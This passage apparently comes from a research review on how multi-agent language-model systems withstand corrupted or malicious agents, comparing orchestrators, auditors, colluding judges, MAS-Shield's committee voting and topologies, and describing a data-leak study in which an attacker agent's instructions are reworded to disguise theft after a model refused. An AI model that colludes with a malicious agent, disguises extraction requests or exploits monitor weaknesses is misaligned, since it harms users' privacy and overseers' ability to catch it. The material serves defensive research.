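Orchestrators may do better against accidental errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They used nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and limit on computing, and did not deliberately corrupt any agent.

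In the "independent" arrangement, the workers never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The centralised arrangement has an orchestrator, the decentralised one has peers that debate, and the hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets workers exchange some messages.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Trace-level error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
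|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The study's best-known figures, amplification of 17.2 and 4.4, are estimates of how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' work. They don't mean that independent groups fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The last column, which is calculated from the success rates, shows much smaller differences, and Kim and colleagues put the amplification of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3.

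The large figures also explain little about performance. In a statistical model that accounted for other features of the groups, the trace-level measure had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658). However, each arrangement had a single value of this measure for all tasks, so there was little variation from which to estimate an effect.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) resembles the detection half of the filter model. It assumes that n workers err independently, that one surviving error ruins the task, and that a hub detects each error with probability d. Without detection, the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. Detection lowers this limit to n(1 − d) if the system can always replace what the hub rejects. The paper cites the factors 17.2 and 4.4 in support, but 17.2 can't be the ratio that the theorem limits, because the largest group that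 Kim and colleagues tested had nine agents and its limit would be nine.

Kim and colleagues also report more direct evidence of filtering. Systems whose agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while the system whose agents work independently made 4.6% more. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to an orchestrator that cross-checks the workers' reasoning before combining it, or to peers who challenge each other.

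The orchestrator was better at finding missing facts than wrong numbers. Agents forgot facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases when working alone, but in 8.3% under an orchestrator. Accumulated numerical errors fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. A missing fact may become obvious when the orchestrator combines several reports, whereas finding a wrong number often requires repeating the calculation.

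Checking also added turns, with the centralised arrangement needing 27.7 on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. The arrangement raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because the workers could study different sources at the same time, but lowered it on a planning task from 57% to 28%.

On web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three companies' model families. This agrees with Naik and colleagues' finding that a strong orchestrator in a mixed system could not fully make up for weak workers.

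By contrast, Xie and colleagues found that false claims planted in an agent spread quickly through systems with a hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. In one of their fitted equations, agents drop a false claim at a rate of 0.025 per step in the decentralised system and zero in the system with a hub. That hub relayed errors without filtering them. A central agent is in a position to check results, but it still needs instructions and evidence to do so.

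The figures for honest mistakes probably overstate how well an orchestrator would handle sabotage. Unlike a saboteur, an honest worker may correct its mistake when the orchestrator asks again, so g can be high even with one worker.

### Correct answers to badly divided tasks

Even a perfect check on results doesn't help if the orchestrator asked for the wrong work. Reid and colleagues warn that an orchestrator may divide a task inconsistently, choose the wrong specialist for a part, or perform worse as the task gets more complicated. These weaknesses affect every worker below it, because they generally can't see the whole task.

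Suppose someone at the shop from the earlier example asks for the day's total sales. The orchestrator assigns one worker to add up the card payments and another to add up the refunds, but leaves out the cash. Both workers return correct figures, which pass any check against their instructions. The orchestrator could find the mistake only by comparing the combined result with the original request.

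Choosing the wrong worker mainly reduces g. After rejecting a false figure, the orchestrator may give the job to a worker that has no access to the sales records, or send it back to the corrupted worker. Recording which worker produced each rejected result would help it avoid the second mistake.

An orchestrator that runs on the same language model as its workers may miss the same errors they do, as happens with voters that share a model. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, five fraud-detection agents derived from one model all overlook the same fraud. Such an orchestrator may be more useful against a clumsy saboteur, whose errors the model would not necessarily make itself.

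### When the checker is corrupted

A designer might add an auditor, a separate agent that checks the others. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six workers, one of them malicious, who all answered the same questions. The table gives accuracy on everyday multiple-choice questions, averaged over five topologies.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% |
| Malicious worker, no defence | 67.2% |
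| Workers reconsider their own answers | 77.6% |
| One dedicated auditor | 81.4% |
| One judge that colludes with the malicious worker | 53.4% |
| One judge, with a one-in-six chance of corruption | 83.8% |
| MAS-Shield | 89.7% |

A judge that colluded with the malicious worker was worse than no judge, because it could approve that worker's answers and reject sound ones, and the other agents had reason to trust it. But a single judge still helped considerably when chance determined whether it was corrupted.

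If accuracy is 81.4% with a sound auditor, 53.4% with a corrupted one and 67.2% with none, a single auditor is better than none unless its chance of corruption exceeds (81.4 − 67.2) / (81.4 − 53.4), or about 51%. This break-even point is much higher than the 7.4% in the earlier example because every run included a malicious worker, so there was always damage to prevent. The estimate is uncertain because a judge with a one-in-six chance of corruption did better than the supposedly sound auditor, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

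MAS-Shield replaces the single judge with several stages:

1. It picks out the 30% of agents with the most central positions and audits their outputs.
2. A small committee of m auditors, drawn at random and running on a cheaper language model, examines each of these outputs. The output passes only if every member approves it.
3. If any member objects, a larger panel of stronger auditors decides by majority vote.

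A corrupted output gets past the committee if all m of its members are corrupt. If f₂ of the n₂ auditors are corrupt, the chance of this is about (f₂/n₂)^m. With 30% corrupt and m = 4, the chance is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

For this bound, Wang and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of the auditors are corrupt and that an attacker can neither predict nor influence the random draw. The calculation also requires every honest auditor to recognise a false output, which is the most doubtful assumption because honest auditors are language models that make mistakes.

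Suppose instead that each honest auditor misses the error 20% of the time, independently of the others. An auditor then approves the false output with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and all four approve it with probability 0.44⁴, or 3.7%. If the honest auditors all miss the same 20% of errors, the chance that all four approve it rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴, or about 21%, and adding auditors can't reduce it below 20%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated attacks might exploit weaknesses in the small models and mislead the whole committee.

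The main experiment could not test the bound directly because it had only six auditors and a committee of three. If fewer than a third of the auditors were corrupt, at most one was, so every committee had an honest majority.

Requiring unanimous approval also causes false alarms. With no attack under way, the committee alone wrongly flagged 10.9% to 12.7% of outputs, depending on the topology. The larger panel reduced the rate to between 1.9% and 3.1%.

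MAS-Shield's high accuracy also depends on having replacement answers. After the auditors block the malicious worker, the orchestrator still has five other workers' answers to the same question, so g is high. An orchestrator that gives each worker a different part of a task would have no other answers to use, and the same auditors might only tell it that a part was missing.

### Measuring detection and recovery separately

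An experiment could estimate d and g by removing one difficulty at a time. The researchers would have one worker return prepared false results, so that they know which results are false, and record whether the orchestrator rejects each one. They would repeat the same tasks in these conditions:

| Condition | Help for the orchestrator | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Detection and recovery together |
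| Known errors | A reliable label on every false result | Recovery |
| Guaranteed replacement | A sound result after every rejection | Detection |
| Both aids | The label and the sound result | Whether it can finish the task at all |

If the orchestrator succeeds 80% of the time with guaranteed replacements and 70% of the time with known errors, its expected success rate in the ordinary condition is 56% (0.8 × 0.7). A higher rate would mean that the errors it detects unaided are also the easier ones to repair. With 400 false results in each condition, a rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

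The researchers would then vary the orchestrator's means of detecting corruption and recovering from it. To detect corruption, it might have the worker's report alone, the original evidence, a test or a second answer. To recover, it might ask the same worker again, ask another worker or do the job itself. The researchers would measure false alarms in runs with no corrupted workers, and how often the orchestrator intervenes too late in runs where the worker can act directly.

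Such an experiment could also test Huang and colleagues' explanation of why a judge with two debaters withstands the corruption of one of them. When a replacement is guaranteed, the rival answer should still improve the success rate if it helps the judge notice the error, but should make little difference if it mainly serves as a replacement.

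## Whether the experiments measure the same thing

Experiments that rank hierarchical, chain and flat systems use these labels for different arrangements and count different events as damage. The table compares the five main studies. It includes Hagag and colleagues' work because others cite it on topology, although the attacker in that work is a user and none of the agents is corrupted.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Chataigner and colleagues | Abedini and colleagues | Hagag and colleagues |
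|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy or star | A judge over two debaters, or a team with a critic | A supervisor with one worker | A hub that answers, hears four leaves and decides | A hub and five leaves that debate | An orchestrator that directs specialists |
| Chain | Specialists who work in sequence | Planner, worker, verifier, deciding agent | Five agents who answer the same question in turn | Not tested | Specialists who work in a fixed order |
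| Flat | Two agents, or one model that plays several characters | The chain with one extra link | Five agents who read all or three of the others | Six agents who all debate with each other | Specialists with no coordinator |
| What is corrupted | One working agent or its messages | One message | One to four answers | One agent | The user's request |
| For how long | The whole run | Once | One answer per chosen agent | All ten rounds | The whole run |
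| Who gives the final answer | A tester, judge, critic or other designated agent | The supervisor or the deciding agent | The hub, the last agent or a vote | Nobody | No single answer, since the agents act |
| What counts as damage | A lower score | A failed task | A changed decision | A sound agent that turns from right to wrong | A completed harmful task |

### Different systems under one label

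Huang and colleagues formally define a hierarchical system as a tree, in which one agent, the root, has no incoming link and every other agent has exactly one. But they also write the structure as A → (B ↔ C), where B and C exchange messages. B then has two incoming links, from A and C, so the system is not a tree. MAD, their most resilient system on programming, isn't a tree either, because its judge receives an answer from each of two debaters. They attribute the resilience of hierarchies to the higher agent's chance to compare several answers, which requires links that their definition rules out.

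In the hierarchical system that Zhou and colleagues tested, the supervisor has only one worker and receives only one version of the evidence. Their flat system is a chain with a bypass, and its members don't confer as equals or vote.

The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their rankings suggest. Huang and colleagues rank hierarchical systems above flat ones, and Zhou and colleagues do the reverse. But in both MAD and Zhou and colleagues' flat system, the agent that decides has a second source when the first one fails. MAD's judge hears from two debaters, and the deciding agent in the flat system receives the evidence by two routes.

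The hub of a star also has a different job in each study. Hagag and colleagues' hub divides the task and hands out the parts. In Chataigner and colleagues' star, the hub answers the whole question, reads the leaves' replies and answers again. Abedini and colleagues' hub is an ordinary debater with more links than the others but no authority over them.

### Points lost and share lost

Even with the same systems and the same runs, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Self-collaboration, a chain, and Camel, a flat system, are an example from Huang and colleagues' programming test with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject:

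- Self-collaboration fell from 76.2 to 40.9. It lost 76.2 − 40.9 = 35.3 points, which is 35.3 / 76.2 = 46% of its intact score.
- Camel fell from 62.2 to 29.3. It lost 62.2 − 29.3 = 32.9 points, which is 32.9 / 62.2 = 53% of its intact score.

The flat system loses fewer points than the chain, but the chain loses a smaller share of its score. A designer who expects a corrupted member may care more about the score that remains, which is 40.9 for the chain and 29.3 for the flat system.

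The same problem affects the comparison with a single agent. Huang and colleagues also applied AutoInject to GPT-3.5 agents working alone and concluded that all three structures are more resilient than one agent. The single agent's average score over the four tasks fell from 48.0 to 31.7, a loss of 16.3 points or 34%. The chains lost 17.4 points or 31%, so the conclusion holds for chains only if resilience means the share of the original score that a system keeps.

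### The mix of tasks in an average

Huang and colleagues' averages also cover a different mix of tasks for each structure. One chain and one flat system ran only on programming, where a corrupted agent does the most harm. Programming therefore accounts for two of the five system-task pairings in each of the chain and flat averages, but only two of the eight in the hierarchical average.

The published averages give every pairing equal weight. With that weighting, the paper's scores by structure agree with its scores by task in every condition, including the one in which the chains lost 37.1 points, so that loss looks more reliable than a comparison with the averages by task had suggested. But the weighting also makes the hierarchical systems look better, because programming counts for less in their average.

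For GPT-3.5 with AutoInject, the programming scores of all six systems are available, so it is possible to recalculate the losses with equal weight for each task:

| Average loss in points | Chains | Flat systems | Hierarchical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Each task weighted equally | 14.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

The order stays the same, but the gap between flat and hierarchical systems shrinks from 9.2 points to 4.8, so about half of the hierarchy's published advantage in this condition came from the mix of tasks.

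### Clean-conditional loss

Zhou and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing each faulty run with its matching clean run. The formula for clean-conditional loss is:

L = (faulty runs that fail although the matching clean run succeeds) / (all faulty runs whose matching clean run succeeds)

Suppose a system solves 70 of 100 tasks without a fault. With a fault, it fails 15 of those 70 but happens to solve 5 of the other 30, so its score falls to 60. That is a drop of 10 points, or 14% of the original score. The clean-conditional loss, which counts only the tasks solved without a fault, is 15/70, or 21%. The 5 new successes raise the score but don't affect the clean-conditional loss.

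This measure ranged from 96.5% to 97.2% for Zhou and colleagues' chain and hierarchical systems, depending on the model, and from 36.8% to 61.6% for their flat system.

Some of this loss can occur without any injected error, because language models vary from run to run. If a system repeats only 90% of its successes when it retries the same tasks, its clean-conditional loss is 10% from this variation alone. Chataigner and colleagues estimate the variation by comparing pairs of uncorrupted runs. The gap that Zhou and colleagues found between the flat system and the other two is too large for ordinary variation to explain, but a gap of a few points would need to be compared with it.

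Abedini and colleagues' attack success rate also depends on runs without an attacker, but it is stricter because it counts only agents that had the right answer before the discussion began. It therefore leaves out the damage an attacker does by preventing the correction of a wrong initial answer that an agent's peers would normally correct.

### Changes that a vote or an average hides

Corruption can change many individual decisions without changing the result of a majority vote. Suppose five agents vote on 100 yes-or-no cases and all agree when none is corrupted. Corruption then changes 200 of their 500 individual decisions, or 40%. If it changes two decisions in every case, the other three agents still win every vote and no group decision changes. If it instead changes three decisions in each of 66 cases and two in another case, 66 group decisions change.

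Chataigner and colleagues measure both individual agents' decisions and the group's vote, and in one of their mesh conditions voting halved the share of changed decisions. Abedini and colleagues report only the individual level. Their attack success rate of 0.33 in fully connected groups means the attacker converted an average of 1.65 of the five sound agents per question. If the six agents had voted, the attacker would have needed three converts for a majority. That rate is therefore compatible with no wrong majorities, or with wrong majorities on 1.65 / 3 = 55% of the questions.

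Average measures of accuracy and bias can also stay the same when the group's decisions change, because opposite changes cancel out. Suppose a system correctly answers "yes" for 200 of 250 men who earn more than $50,000. Corruption then changes 50 of those answers to "no" and the 50 wrong answers to "yes". The system is still right about 80% of these men, so the gap between men and women stays the same, even though 100 answers have changed.

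This happened with Gemma-4-12B. When Chataigner and colleagues replaced the fourth agent's answer in a chain, up to 20% of the final decisions changed, but the measured gap between men and women hardly changed.

A successful result can also hide errors made along the way. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests of protective checks, the unprotected flat system completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence at an intermediate step. Those errors did no harm because sound evidence arrived by another route. If that route changed, the same errors could cause tasks to fail.

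### Harmful actions without a completed task

Hagag and colleagues count completed harmful tasks separately from runs in which the agents took some harmful action but did not finish. Adding the two together changes the order on the desktop. With GPT-4o, the numbers out of 44 harmful tasks were:

| | One agent | Star | Chain | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the harmful task | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
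| Took at least one harmful action | 10 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The single agent looks safest if only completed tasks count. If any harmful action counts, the star is safest and the single agent ties with the chain for the worst result. An unfinished task can still do harm, since someone who receives a threatening letter is harmed even if the agent never sends the other nine. The differences in the second row are at most three tasks, so they are weak evidence for the star, but they show how much the single agent's apparent safety depends on its failure to finish.

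### Leaks of private data

A corrupted member can also do damage without making any answer wrong. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how much private information one agent could extract from another. They gave a target agent a made-up document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name, birth date, country and identification number. The whole group then discussed a harmless question, such as what the identification number on an adoption certificate is for.

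The attacker's instructions presented its requests for information as necessary for the task. An earlier version told it openly to steal the data, and the model often refused. After at most ten rounds, a program searched the attacker's last message for the private details, and a language model judged whether a reader could infer any of the others. The leakage rate is:

Private details recovered from the attacker's last message / all private details in the documents

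Liu and colleagues compared six topologies with four, five or six agents. Fully connected groups and stars whose leaves also formed a ring leaked the most, while chains and trees leaked the least. Leakage rose when the attacker was closer to the target or the target was more central, and most of it occurred in the first few rounds. Changing the language model changed the amount of leakage, but these patterns broadly held.

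Liu and colleagues therefore recommend sparse or hierarchical connections, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that an extra link made a system much more resilient. Both can be right, because a link that carries a spare copy of the evidence can also leak a secret. A designer who measures only completed tasks would notice the added resilience but not the leak.

The leakage rate gives a country the same weight as an identification number, although location details leaked more readily than identity credentials. Two topologies with equal rates could therefore expose people to quite different risks. The rate also excludes private details that reach the other agents but do not appear in the attacker's last message.

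### Small deviations in each agent

A system may be badly damaged even when the damage is hard to see in any one agent. Suppose no agent deviates from its normal behavior by more than 3%, but the whole system deviates by 50%. A monitor that checked each agent separately and raised an alarm at 5% would not detect the damage.

If each agent independently had a 3% chance of an error and any error spoiled the result, five agents would fail in 1 − 0.97⁵ = 14% of runs, and it would take about 23 agents to reach 50%. In a small group, a gap between 3% and 50% would therefore suggest that agents amplify each other's deviations. The gap could also arise if the measure is more sensitive for the system than for a single agent, so researchers need to use the same scale for both.

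### Conditions for a fair comparison

To attribute a difference in resilience to topology, researchers would have to hold the following conditions fixed:

- Models: every arrangement should run on the same language models, and the comparison should cover several. In a further test by Huang and colleagues with Llama-3.1-70B and AutoInject, flat systems lost 40.2 points and chains 35.1, the reverse of their usual order. Hierarchical systems still lost the least, at 20.5.
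- Number of agents: one corrupted member is half of Camel but a fifth of MetaGPT. Zhou and colleagues' chain has four agents, and their hierarchical system has two.
- Roles: the same specialists should appear in each arrangement. A hierarchy also needs a leader, so the other arrangements should receive one more ordinary agent to keep the numbers equal.
- Information available: either every agent sees the original task or only the first agent does, in all the arrangements alike.
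- Aggregation rule: a vote in one arrangement and a designated agent in another would mix two effects. Researchers could run each topology with both rules.
- Cost: in one round, five fully connected agents send 20 messages if each writes to all the others, while a star needs 8 and a chain 4. More messages give agents more chances to notice an error. A fair test would give each arrangement the same budget and let the chain spend what it saves on extra checks.
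- Position of the corrupted agent: researchers should corrupt every position in turn, including the orchestrator and the agent that gives the final answer.

The last condition matters even for the hierarchical systems that did well. On arithmetic problems, Huang and colleagues corrupted a second member of AgentVerse along with the solver. With AutoTransform, the system scored 16% when only the solver was corrupted, 14% when the critic was corrupted too, and 2% when the solver and planner were corrupted. With AutoInject, the scores were 20%, 14% and 12%. There were only 50 problems, so the system solved six fewer with a corrupted planner than with a corrupted critic under AutoTransform, and one fewer under AutoInject.

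Huang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison in another small test, which used four GPT-3.5 agents and the same 50 arithmetic problems in both arrangements. A star with a leader and three workers solved 18 problems when intact, 15 with AutoTransform and 14 with AutoInject. A fully connected group solved 14, 10 and 8. The star lost fewer problems than the group, but the difference was only one problem with AutoTransform and two with AutoInject. Huang and colleagues also give no separate result for a corrupted leader, the case in which Abedini and colleagues found the star weakest.
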